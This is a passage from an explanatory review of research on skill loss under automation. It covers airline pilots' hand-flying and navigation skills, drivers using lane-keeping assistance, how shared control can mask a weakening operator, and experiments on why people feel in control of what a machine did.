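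The studies also made different comparisons. The 747 is a long-haul aircraft, so its pilots probably resembled the group that did worst in Europe, but the American researchers had no short-haul pilots to compare them with. They asked whether hand flying was good enough, and whether it was better preserved than navigation. They cite Ebbatson's results as agreeing with their own, since both studies found some loss of skill.

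Findings on the effect of recent practice still conflict. In the 747 study, it made no significant difference on the arrival or approach, but only two of those pilots ever practised with everything off, so the study could hardly have detected an effect. Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's results are better evidence on this point. By contrast, Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, graded 30 US airline pilots on raw-data flying and found no significant difference between those who flew large long-range aircraft and those who flew smaller ones with many more landings. With 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

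Together, the studies make it likely that pilots become less precise at hand flying when they seldom do it, but that most airline pilots keep enough skill to land safely. The evidence on cognitive skills comes from fewer pilots, but the errors were more serious. Failing to start a descent, for example, leaves the plane thousands of feet too high, which is worse than flying an approach 5 knots too fast.

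### Pilots who stopped flying

Some researchers have tested the same pilots repeatedly, but those pilots flew little or not at all, so the studies measure the effect of disuse without automation. Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, followed people who had just qualified to fly light aircraft. At their licence test, they got about 9% of the measured items wrong. Two years later they got 42% wrong, and most of the loss came in the first eight months.

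The losses included hand-eye skills as well as cognitive ones. Scores for steep turns, which depend heavily on controlling the plane, fell from 79% to 38%, though scores for straight and level flight hardly changed. The pilots were beginners, with an average of only 162 flying hours at the end of the study, and half of the original 42 had dropped out by then. Their results suggest that hand-eye skills last only if people first learn them very well, which Casner and colleagues also assume. Bainbridge's worry about operators trained after automation therefore applies to pilots too.

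*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. On a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, the pilots who had been away often knew what information they wanted but could not find it in the flight computer. Those away longest were also more likely to engage the automation in the wrong mode. They remembered the general principles of flight well.

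Much of what these pilots had lost was therefore skill in running the automation, which also takes practice. Time away did not explain everything, though. When air traffic control asked each crew to hold (fly a racetrack-shaped pattern while waiting), half of the 24 pilots programmed the hold incorrectly, and current pilots did no better than the others. Without earlier scores, the study can't show whether the pilots who got it wrong had lost the skill or never learned it well.

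### Asiana 214

People often cite accidents as proof that pilots have lost their skills. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Haslbeck and colleagues name this crash and Air France 447 as prominent disasters that indicate weak manual flying.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor their airspeed. The pilot had also unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, and the crew abandoned the landing too late. The board recommended that the airline's pilots fly by hand more often because it thought this would make them more proficient. That partly supports the commentators, but it does not establish that this pilot had once flown such approaches better. The board also listed inadequate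 training in visual approaches among the contributing factors, which points to never-skilling as much as to atrophy.

Accident counts don't settle whether pilots have lost skill. Leonidov found 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which an airliner's crew lost control in flight, and reports that manual flying skill played a part in 41 of them. But the manual flying category includes any wrong control input and late recognition of what the plane was doing, and a startled pilot can make either mistake without having lost any skill.

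### How pilots rate themselves

In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots said their manual skills had declined and 16% thought automation had made no difference. The other 7%, many of them young pilots still gaining experience on large aircraft, thought their skills had improved. Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, also said that pilots are gradually losing their manual flying skills, in an interview in The New Indian Express, *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026), but gave no measurements.

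Pilots can know that a skill has declined without knowing whether enough of it is left. Gillen surveyed the 30 US pilots and then had them fly five manoeuvres on raw data, without a briefing. About four in five agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined, but all 30 agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Their average grade was below the standard on every manoeuvre, ranging from less than 2.4 for holding to 3.2 for takeoff.

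The pilots' answers did not correlate with their grades, and Gillen concluded that they had a false sense of confidence. This seems right for the group as a whole, but it is less clear that individual pilots couldn't judge their own skill. Nearly all of them answered "strongly agree" or "somewhat agree" when asked if they could fly the manoeuvres, and answers that vary so little can't track skill very closely.

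The private pilots in Childs and colleagues' study gave more detailed ratings. Eight months after their licence test, they predicted their overall performance moderately well (a correlation of 0.50) and judged it better after they had flown (0.69). For single tasks, the average correlation was only 0.36. A pilot could therefore know that they were out of practice and still spend their next lesson on the wrong manoeuvre. Lubold and colleagues also found that what some pilots thought they had done differed from what they had done. One who had been away for over a year admitted to having had "the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

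Pilots in these studies may have overrated themselves by drawing the wrong conclusion from flying they did by hand. They knew when the autopilot was flying, so they did not mistake its work for their own. Of Gillen's pilots, 80% strongly agreed that they usually fly by hand below 10,000 feet, but the survey did not establish whether they had the flight director on. If they did, they were practicing how to follow its commands, and a smooth approach was poor evidence of how they would fly without it.

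## How much skill do drivers lose?

Nobody has measured this well enough to give a figure. In the best withdrawal experiment so far, drivers wandered more in their lane soon after losing a lane-keeping system, but they had used it for only 80 minutes. No published study appears to have tested drivers' unassisted steering before and after years of using such a system.

People use "deskilling" for three effects that have different causes. A takeover effect is poor driving in the first seconds after automation hands back control, usually because the driver had lost track of the road. An after-effect comes from habits that suited the assisted car, such as steering too little in bends because a motor used to add the rest. It fades within minutes or days as the driver adjusts. A lasting loss of skill is atrophy itself, and has the least evidence of the three.

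### Taking over from automation

Researchers have studied takeover effects by far the most. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a 2019 review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) describes a stabilisation period after the automation switches off, when the driver is in charge but may still control the car poorly.

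Drivers can also be slow to react before any handover. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a simulator experiment at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres with or without automation. Those with automation took longer to react to hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign, yet rated their own awareness more highly. Their slower reactions were a lapse of attention, since six kilometres is too short for a driving skill to fade.

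The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) tested whether such lapses get better or worse with experience. If drivers respond badly because they don't yet understand the system's limits, they should improve as they use it, but if the system is making them careless, they should get worse. Forty-eight people drove a simulator four times with lane-keeping, adaptive cruise control, both or neither, and met an emergency in the first and last sessions. Getting used to the assistance did not lead to worse responses. That is reassuring about driving with the assistance on, but the experiment did not measure how well people drove after losing it.

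### Slower stopping

Even people who are paying attention can react more slowly when they expect help. Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues tested this in *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (2025), using a task loosely modelled on driving. People pressed a key with a certain force to track something on a screen, much as a driver holds a speed with the accelerator. When the screen turned red, they had to stop. In some conditions, the researchers told them that an AI would usually, but not always, stop for them.

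In the preprint *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*, which reports 40 participants, people stopped significantly more slowly when the AI failed to step in than when stopping was entirely up to them. Bissett said on the podcast Remaining Human that nearly all of them slowed down, even though they had no phone to look at and nothing to watch except the screen.

This slowness is an immediate effect of reliance, not atrophy. The participants were slow while they still expected help, and a short laboratory task is too brief for anyone to lose the ability to stop pressing a key.

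### Eighty minutes of lane-keeping

*Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018) came closer to testing unassisted skill. Forty-eight people aged 25 to 54 each made eight drives of about 20 minutes on a simulated country road, spread over three days within a week. Thirty steered by hand for the first two drives, used lane-keeping for the next four, and steered by hand again for the last two. The other 18 steered by hand throughout. From the second drive to the seventh, everyone also did tasks on a touchscreen, such as finding a song or dialling a number.

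Miller measured how much the car wandered from side to side, using the standard deviation of its position in the lane. Touchscreen tasks tend to make drivers wander more, so it is fairest to compare drives that both had tasks or both had none. Miller's statistical model implies these changes:

| Drives compared | Drivers who had lane-keeping | Drivers who always steered |
|---|---|---|
| Drive 2 to drive 7, both with touchscreen tasks | 16% more wandering | 9% less |
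| Drive 1 to drive 8, both without tasks | 4% more wandering | 13% less |

In the first drive after losing lane-keeping, the assisted group steered less steadily than before they had it. On a straight road, their wandering grew from about 11 inches to about 13, in a lane that left some 37 inches on each side of a centred car. By the last drive, they were steering about as well as they had at the start. They were still behind the other group, but mainly because those drivers had improved with practice in the simulator, so the gap looks more like missed learning than lost skill.

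Longer glances at the touchscreen, rather than worse steering, may explain some of the extra wandering in drive 7. The assisted group's average glance had lengthened from 1.5 to 1.9 seconds, while the other group's had stayed at 1.5. At 50 miles an hour, the car travels about eight metres further during the longer glance. The assisted drivers also left themselves less time to avoid hitting the car ahead. Disuse can't explain that change, because they had worked the pedals themselves in every drive. They had probably become less cautious.

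To measure mental workload, Miller also taped a small motor to each driver's neck and timed how quickly they pressed a button when it vibrated. The assisted drivers again improved, but by less than the group that always steered. Between drives 2 and 7, they got about 78 milliseconds faster, compared with about 125 for the other group.

These results are evidence of an after-effect. Both final drives were on the same day as the last assisted one, with ten-minute breaks between drives, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning. It also cannot show how fast the effect faded, because drive 8 had no touchscreen tasks and would have been easier anyway. The lane-keeping system steered by itself unless the driver intervened, which makes it closer to traded control than to a motor that helps someone steer.

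### Losing a guiding force

A motor that helps someone steer may leave a different after-effect. In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) criticised systems that push continuously on the steering wheel or accelerator during ordinary driving. They accepted that such systems improve steering and reduce workload while they are on, but asked what happens when the force suddenly stops. Little research had examined this in cars, so they relied on experiments on how people learn movements.

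In a 1997 experiment, people reached for a target while a robot arm pushed their hands sideways. Their hands curved off course at first, but with practice they learned to compensate and reach straight. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, their hands curved the opposite way. A driver used to a motor helping to steer through bends could likewise drift too far outward when the motor cuts out.

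De Winter and Dodou also worried about longer-term effects. They described an experiment by Winstein and colleagues in which people learned to move a lever they could not see to a target position. A physical block stopped the lever at the target in 83% of attempts for one group, and less and less often for the other. When the block was removed, the first group was less accurate than the second, especially after a night's sleep. By analogy, drivers who always feel a guiding force may gradually lose the skill of steering by sight alone.

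De Winter and Dodou concluded that assistance should leave competent drivers alone in routine situations and step in only when they stray beyond acceptable limits. Their argument is strongest for the first moments after a motor cuts out. It is weaker for skill atrophy, because the people who used the lever were learners. Drivers who often switch between assisted and unassisted cars may also learn to handle both, as people do with cars whose brakes feel different.

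### Long-term users

Evidence on long-term users of driver-assistance systems is mostly anecdotal. De Winter and colleagues judged that experiments on deskilling were scarce and that the existing evidence, mainly about pilots, was correlational. They also mentioned interviews in which some users of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, said they felt uncomfortable or a little scared when they had to drive a manual car. Their discomfort could reflect lost skill, lost confidence or an unfamiliar car.

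Recent field studies have followed new users for weeks, but mainly to see how they behave with the assistance available. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety gave 30 drivers cars that combine adaptive cruise control and lane-centring for several weeks. AAA Western and Central New York's *Trust but Verify* reports that the drivers' attention to driving tended to drop, though they also used the assistance more when the road was less demanding. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people drove for four weeks with Pilot Assist, a similar system from Volvo. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. Less attention means less mental practice, but neither result measures unassisted skill.

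For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers, some of whom thought their own skills had declined. Their examples were mostly about parking. One man said his wife could no longer reverse into a space properly when a garage lent her a car without a rear-view camera. A camera does not steer, so this is not shared control, but she had apparently stopped practising judging distances without one. Nearly three quarters of the drivers had driven their current car for less than two years, and the study did not test their driving.

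A 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, described by de Winter and colleagues, suggests that even a real loss of steering skill might be brief. People trained for one or eight hours to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead despite disturbances. Those who came back after one or two years were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. Most drivers have had much more than eight hours of practice, so they might recover at least as quickly.

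Quick recovery makes atrophy hard to tell apart from an after-effect, since both could disappear during one manual drive. A long-term study that tests drivers repeatedly could separate them. An after-effect should appear within the first few weeks of using the system and then stay about the same size, while atrophy should keep growing for years.

Such a study could recruit people who are buying cars with lane-centring and disable it for a random half, leaving automatic emergency braking on for everyone. Researchers would test both groups' manual driving at the start, after a month, and then every year. They would tell drivers that the assistance was off and give them time to settle, which would remove most of the takeover effect. The test would need crosswinds, faint lane lines and sharp bends, because an easy road might not reveal a loss. The study would also need far more people than Miller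 had. A simple comparison needs about 175 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

### Learning in an assisted car

There appears to be even less evidence on people who learn to drive in heavily assisted cars. One driver whom Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed thought beginners should learn without the systems so that they know what to do when they don't have them. This worry about never-skilling is plausible, but it is only an opinion.

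The closest experiments tested milder kinds of help. In one that de Winter and Dodou describe, people without a driving licence practised staying in the middle of a lane in a simulator. The seat vibrated for one group whenever they were more than half a metre from the centre, and for another whenever they were closer than that. The first group did better, both during practice and after the vibrations stopped. Both groups still had to make every steering correction themselves, so we can infer little from the result about learners whose car makes the corrections for them.

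Novices would be easier to study than experienced drivers, because they have no earlier skill to measure first. A driving school could randomly assign learners to cars with lane-centring on or off, give them the same number of lessons, and test everyone with it off. The study might take months rather than years.

### Crashes prevented

Drivers could lose some skill and still crash less. The best evidence of a benefit is for automatic emergency braking. In a 2017 study of US police reports, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning had about 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than similar cars without them. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US government reported similar reductions of 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

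Automatic emergency braking probably deprives drivers of little practice. As de Winter and colleagues point out, it brakes only at the last possible moment, for instance when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, and no driver keeps a foot on the accelerator trusting it to stop the car. Some drivers may brake a little later because they know it is there, as Bissett's results might suggest. If so, the crash figures for equipped cars already include the effect of later braking, but they leave out crashes that the same people have in other cars.

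The evidence for steering assistance is weaker, although the potential benefit is large. Miller cites an official estimate that 54% of US road deaths in 2014 involved a vehicle crossing an edge line or centre line. Cicchino found in 2018 that cars with lane departure warnings had 11% fewer crashes of the kinds the warnings are meant to prevent, but a warning leaves all the steering to the driver. In 2024, the Insurance Institute reported no convincing evidence that systems combining lane-centring with adaptive cruise control prevent crashes. There is therefore much less evidence of a safety benefit for lane-centring, which replaces most steering practice, than for emergency braking, which replaces hardly any.

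Whether a driving aid's benefit outweighs a loss of skill depends on how often people drive without it. Suppose a steering system prevents 11% of lane-departure crashes while it is working, and 80% of a driver's lane-departure crashes would otherwise happen during that time. The system then prevents 8.8% of all the driver's lane-departure crashes. The driver's risk when the system isn't working could rise by 44% before the benefit disappeared (0.088 ÷ 0.20). If only 30% of the crashes would otherwise happen while the system was working, a rise of about 5% would cancel the benefit.

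National crash rates can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Bissett noted in the podcast interview that US road deaths rose from about 1.1 to 1.33 per 100 million vehicle miles between 2013 and 2022, as driver assistance spread, but suggested that phones might be a bigger cause. Insurers' records could be more useful. Researchers could compare people who switched to a car without lane-centring after years of using it with people who had never used it. If the first group crashed more often, and the difference grew with years of use, that would suggest drivers were losing skill that matters on the road.

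## How can good joint performance hide a weaker operator?

If drivers do lose steering skill, their cars may show little sign of it while the assistance is on, even if the drivers are neither confused nor overconfident. The driver and the assistance together determine the car's position in its lane, and many combinations of their steering would put it in the same place. Someone who knows only that the car stayed in its lane therefore can't work out how much each contributed.

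### A car in a crosswind

An invented example shows how much a machine can hide. A steady crosswind pushes a car sideways with a force of 0.4, in arbitrary units. The driver and a lane-keeping motor both steer back towards the centre of the lane, and each steers harder the further the car is from it. Their correction strength is how hard they steer back for each metre the car is off centre. The car settles where their combined steering balances the wind:

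offset from lane centre = wind ÷ (driver's correction strength + motor's correction strength)

If the driver's strength is 1, the car settles 0.40 m from the centre with the motor off (0.4 ÷ 1). With the motor on at a strength of 3, it settles 0.10 m from the centre (0.4 ÷ (1 + 3)).

If the driver's strength fell by half over several years, the offset without the motor would double to 0.80 m. With the motor on, it would rise by only 1.4 cm, to 0.114 m (0.4 ÷ 3.5). The drivers in Miller's simulator typically wandered by about 28 cm even on a straight road, so nobody would spot an extra 1.4 cm by watching the car.

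The stronger the motor, the less of the decline shows:

| Motor's correction strength | Offset before the decline | Offset after the decline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0.40 m | 0.80 m | 100% |
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.267 m | 33% |
| 3 | 0.10 m | 0.114 m | 14% |
| 9 | 0.04 m | 0.042 m | 5% |

When the driver's strength falls by a small percentage, the offset rises by about that percentage multiplied by the driver's share of the total strength. If the driver supplies a quarter of the correction, a 1% drop in the driver's strength moves the car only about 0.25% further from the centre. Decline is therefore hardest to see in the cars that leave the driver the least to do, where the driver also gets the least practice.

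The motor's strength may also change. If it rises from 3 to 3.5 while the driver's falls to 0.5, the total is 4 again and the offset returns to 0.10 m, so the offset no longer shows the driver's decline. The motor could become stronger because the manufacturer updates the software or because the owner buys a newer car. The system could also be designed to adjust its own strength. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) belongs to a line of research on robots that adjust their help to the person to improve their joint performance. If an update raised the motor's strength to 7, the offset would fall to 0.053 m, and the car would keep its lane better than before even though the driver's strength had halved.

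### Recording the two inputs separately

The loss shows up if the car logs how hard the driver and the motor each steer. In the example, each one's steering effort is its correction strength times the offset.

| | Before the decline | Driver halved, motor at 3 | Driver halved, motor at 3.5 | Driver unchanged, motor at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.10 m | 0.114 m | 0.10 m | 0.057 m |
| Driver's effort | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
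| Motor's effort | 0.30 | 0.343 | 0.35 | 0.343 |
| Driver's share of the effort | 25% | 14% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Driver's effort ÷ offset | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the driver's strength halves and the motor stays at 3, the driver's share of the effort falls from 25% to 14%, a much clearer signal than 1.4 cm. But a driver who is as good as ever in a car with a stronger motor, shown in the last column, produces exactly the same two efforts as the weakened driver in the second column. Only the offset differs between these cases. Dividing the driver's effort by the offset gives the driver's correction strength, and adding the two efforts together gives the force of the wind. In this simple model, a log of both inputs and the car's position is therefore enough to detect a loss of strength that the position alone would hide.

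Real logs contain some information about skill, though they are less tidy. In *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction*, Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues (2019) had 40 people try to swing a simulated pendulum upright and balance it. In assisted attempts, a robot cancelled their unhelpful pushes but never added its own. People succeeded in 35% of attempts without this help and 79% with it.

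Half of the participants worked alone first and had the robot's help a week later. The robot tended to cancel a larger share of pushes from those who had done worse alone. The correlations were modest, between 0.24 and 0.43 depending on how the researchers scored performance. The share of cancelled pushes correlated more strongly with performance in the same attempt (0.60 to 0.71), but that is less surprising because bad pushes lead to both cancellations and poor performance. The weaker correlations are more useful here because they link cancellations logged during assistance to skill measured without it. They are too weak to grade an individual, but they come from single attempts, and an average over many attempts would probably do better.

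Driver and motor can be compared this easily only because their efforts add up. When a machine raises an alarm and a person decides whether to act on it, their contributions can't be added together. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure from information theory for such cases. It is roughly the proportion of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the machine detected and did. They calculate that the person's share is often low even when designers leave major functions to the person, so being "in the loop" is poor evidence that someone contributes much. The measure assumes that neither the person nor the machine changes over time, so tracking a decline would require recalculating it for each period.

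### Machines that respond to errors

How much a machine hides also depends on how it calculates its help. With fixed-weight blending, a correct command from the machine shrinks the person's error by a constant factor. If α is 0.75, a driver's error of 2 degrees becomes an error of 0.5 degrees in what the car does, and 4 degrees becomes 1 degree, so the car's error still doubles when the driver's does. Anyone who knows α and the machine's command can also calculate the driver's command from what the car does.

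That proportion no longer holds if α rises when the driver does badly. Raising α to 0.875 for the driver who is 4 degrees out brings the car's error back down to 0.5 degrees. The motor in the crosswind has a similar effect without any change of settings, because it steers harder when the car is further off centre and so makes up for part of what the driver fails to do.

The contrast is clearest for a single command. Over a stretch of road, even a machine with a fixed α detects the drift from the driver's last error and accounts for it in its next command. Fixed-weight blending can therefore hide more of the driver's error than you would expect from its weight alone.

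In an experiment reported in *A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (Ruiz-Ruiz, Urdiales and colleagues, 2023), ten volunteers traced small circles in the air with each hand while a robot gripped their forearm. In some tests the robot only followed their movements. In others it continuously scored its own command and the volunteer's for smoothness and direction, and weighted each accordingly. With this help, the volunteers' tracing errors became smaller and varied less from person to person.

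A person's weaker hand can stand in for a weaker operator. Across the ten volunteers Ruiz-Ruiz and colleagues tested, the robot's help made no significant difference to the gap in performance between their hands. It did narrow the gap for the third of volunteers with the largest one, but that is only three or four people, and the researchers added this comparison after the main one found no significant difference. They wanted to even out performance, which is good for a patient with a weak arm. But it would also give a therapist who saw only the finished circles less evidence of the weakness. The researchers logged the human and robot commands separately at every point, so the information still existed.

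Engineers have long known that automatic control can hide equipment faults in the same way. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the problem is beyond control. In the lane example, this would happen if the wind slowly got stronger and the motor compensated.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a fuel leak that an autopilot hid. As fuel drained from one side of a three-engined airliner, the autopilot turned the control wheel to keep the plane level. The crew discovered the leak because the flight engineer noticed an odd fuel reading and the captain then saw that the wheel was "cocked to the right". The wheel's position showed the correction that had kept the plane's path looking normal.

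### Taking turns

Under traded control, the person's performance can be measured separately, as long as somebody logs who had control. In the same crosswind, the offset would double from 0.40 m to 0.80 m on the stretches that the driver steered alone, and stay at 0.13 m on those that the motor steered alone.

Averaging the manual and automated stretches together would still hide much of the change. If the driver steers for a tenth of the trip, the average offset rises only from 0.16 m to 0.20 m. The manual stretches may also be a poor sample of what the person can do. Drivers may choose to steer by hand only on easy roads, or may have to do so just after the automation has given up, when they would drive badly anyway. A long-haul captain who lands three or four times a month provides few manual stretches to examine. Under continuous shared control, there may be none.

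### Near misses and safety records

People often realise they are rusty only after a scare. The lane in Miller's simulator left about 94 cm on each side of a centred car. With the motor off, an ordinary crosswind would push the weakened driver in the example 80 cm off centre, leaving 14 cm to the line, and the driver would probably slow down or decide to practise. The same driver has more than 80 cm to spare with the motor on, and so has no reason to slow down or practise.

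Safety records can also hide a weaker operator, because they measure the operator and the assistance together. In an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, students practised racing laps in a driving simulator, some alone and some with blended assistance at an α of 0.8. The assisted students had significantly fewer collisions during practice, but when everyone drove alone afterwards, their lap times had improved less than those of the students who had practised alone. The study was small, with only ten students in each group. They were learning a new task for about an hour, so this was missed learning rather than atrophy, but a collision record could hide either.

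A record of the driver and the system together is still the right one for some purposes. An insurer covering one car whose lane-keeping is always on has good reason to care about their joint record, and little reason to care which of them is doing the work. But a bus company that moves its drivers between new and old buses needs to know what they can do by themselves, and it can't learn that from years of clean driving in the new buses.

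### Reaching the machine's limits

The decline shows in full when the assistance fails, and also when it is working but has reached its limit. Suppose the motor can supply an effort of 0.4 at most, and a gust doubles the wind to 0.8. The driver has to supply the other 0.4. The driver at full strength does this with the car 0.40 m off centre, but the weakened driver doesn't do it until the car is 0.80 m off. The difference between their positions, which was 1.4 cm in the ordinary wind, is 40 cm in the gust, and neither driver has had any warning of it.

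Something similar happened to a China Airlines 747 in 1985, although the autopilot was compensating for a failing engine, not a weaker pilot. In Norman's account, it did so until it could do no more, and the plane then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. US investigators found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, according to This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*.

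A sudden failure of the assistance also makes it hard for operators to recognise that their own skill has declined. A driver whose car lurches towards the line just as the motor cuts out may reasonably blame the wind or the car. Bainbridge made this point about plant operators, arguing that someone who takes over with rusty skills will find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged action. The driver may therefore learn very little from one bad drift, even though it is the first real evidence of decline in years.

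### What the example leaves out

The driver in the example has a fixed correction strength, whatever the motor does. Real drivers may ease off because the motor is there, and a log of both inputs isn't enough to distinguish that from lost skill. The log can still show that someone is contributing less, which is a good reason to test them with the assistance off.

The example also treats skill as only how strongly the driver corrects. Bainbridge thought that unused physical skills also lose their fine timing. A driver who corrects late will weave from side to side, and a steady crosswind is the wrong test for that. The motor might smooth out the weaving, or the driver and the motor might both correct the same drift and make the weaving worse. In the second case, assistance would expose the decline instead of hiding it.

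The two-unknowns problem mainly affects people who see only the car. A driver holding the wheel can feel the motor pulling, at least where it acts on the steering column, and in the example that pull grows from 0.30 to 0.343 as the driver's own steering weakens. The driver therefore has more information than someone who sees only the car's position, but may still mistake some of the motor's work for their own.

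## Why do people take credit for what the machine did?

People judge how much control they have partly by how well a task is going, so a machine that improves the result can make them feel more in control even while it overrides some of their actions. This has happened in several experiments with simple computer games, mostly when the help was hard to detect. When people could tell that the machine had taken over, they felt less in control.

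Operators have also misread machines in real cockpits and cars, but games are better for finding out why, because the experimenter has a record of every command and whether the player or the machine gave it. Nobody in these games had to judge a skill they had built up over years, so the results explain how drivers could mistake the motor's work for their own but don't establish that they do.

### Prediction and success

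In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) distinguishes the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action, from who actually performed it. A driver can feel in control of a correction that the motor made. Psychologists have two main accounts of where this feeling comes from.

According to the comparator account, the brain predicts the effect of each movement and compares the prediction with what happens. A driver who turns the wheel slightly left expects the car to move slightly left. If it does, the movement feels like the driver's own doing. That feeling weakens if the car responds late or goes somewhere else. Researchers devised this model to explain how people correct a movement while making it, and later used it to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is moving them. Sato and Yasuda, in *Illusion of sense of self-agency* (2005), found support for the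 model in healthy people, who felt less like the source of a tone when they could not predict the tone.

The other account is that people work out afterwards whether they caused something. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they caused an event if they thought of it just beforehand, the event matched the thought, and no other cause was obvious. In one of his experiments, participants stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward, so that the helper's arms appeared where the participants' own would be. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance reported some control over the helper's hands. The comparator account can't easily explain this, because the participants made no movement of their own on which to base a prediction.

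*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) applies the same reasoning to tasks with a goal. People assume that being in control leads to success, so when they succeed, they infer that they were in control, even though success can have other causes. Metcalfe, Eich and Miele (2013) point out that people can judge an outcome largely from information outside themselves, which makes the outcome a poor guide to whether they produced it. For example, a passenger can see as well as the driver can that the car is in its lane.

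Assistance is a good way to test the two accounts against each other. When a machine overrides a poor command, the result differs from what the person predicted but is better. The comparator account implies the person will feel less in control, while the inference account implies they will feel more.

### Catching Xs by magic

In *Metacognition of Agency* (2007), Metcalfe and Greene had people play a game in which they moved a cursor to touch falling Xs and avoid falling Os. In some rounds, players got credit for an X when the cursor had only come close to it. People felt more in control when they did well, but they also noticed when something other than their own movements was responsible for the result. Metcalfe and Greene concluded that people are sensitive to how much control they have.

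Both findings appear in a later version of the game. Metcalfe, Eich and Castel (2010), in *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan*, had people of different ages rate their performance and their control from 0 to 100 after every 15-second round. The table shows how much magic raised each measure compared with ordinary rounds.

| Group | Xs caught | Rating of own performance | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
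| 43 college students | +12 percentage points | +12.6 | +4.8 |
| 23 older adults, average age 78 | +23 percentage points | +12.4 | +10.2 |
| 36 children, average age 9 | +13 percentage points | +7.8 | +7.2 |

The students knew they hadn't earned all of the improvement, yet they still rated their control about 5 points higher than in ordinary rounds. The children took full credit, since the small gap between their two increases could easily be due to chance. The older adults discounted the magic less than the students did. Older drivers might likewise take more credit for a motor's work, but the older adults in this study may just have had less experience with computer games and mice.

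### Weighing the two cues

The leading theory of how the two accounts fit together is cue integration, which Moore and Fletcher proposed in 2012. On this theory, the brain uses both cues and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. In a simple form:

felt control = w × control suggested by the comparison + (1 − w) × control suggested by success

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the comparison becomes more reliable. In the usual statistical version, a cue's reliability is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and w is the comparison's share of the total reliability.

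In this invented example, the weight w determines whether a machine's help lowers or raises felt control. Suppose a driver steering alone would rate their control 8 out of 9 based on the comparison and 5 based on success. With a machine helping, the driver's predictions fail more often but the car does better, so the ratings become 5 and 8. If w is 0.8, the help lowers felt control from 7.4 to 5.6. If w is 0.3, the same help raises it from 5.9 to 7.1.

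Continuous steering probably makes w small. Someone who presses a button and waits for a tone has one prediction to check. A driver makes small steering movements all the time, and the car is still responding to one when the next begins. Wen and colleagues argue that in tasks like this, people can predict only the general flow of events, not the effect of every action. Wind and uneven roads also move the car, so a small mismatch need not mean a machine has intervened.

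### Ignored key presses

Wen and colleagues tested this with 17 students, who steered a dot across a screen into a square as quickly as they could. The dot moved by itself, and each tap of a left or right key turned it 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. After each of 60 trials, the students rated how much they had controlled the dot on a scale from 1 to 9.

In half the trials, the computer helped by ignoring mistakes. Whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, key presses that would have turned it away had no effect. The researchers warned the students that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but did not mention any help.

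| Delay | Key presses ignored with help | Effect of help on speed | Effect of help on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

At the longest delay, students felt more in control when the computer discarded half of their key presses than when it acted on all of them. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was heading for the target. A statistical model of the results indicated that the computer's help made students feel more in control entirely by improving their performance.

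Wen and colleagues take the result at 100 milliseconds as support for cue integration. They reason that with such a short delay, the students could rely on the comparison and had little need to infer control from success. But the help did not make the students significantly faster at that delay, so the students had little extra success to take credit for. It is more surprising that their felt control did not fall, even though almost a third of their key presses did nothing. If the comparator account were complete, those presses should have reduced it.

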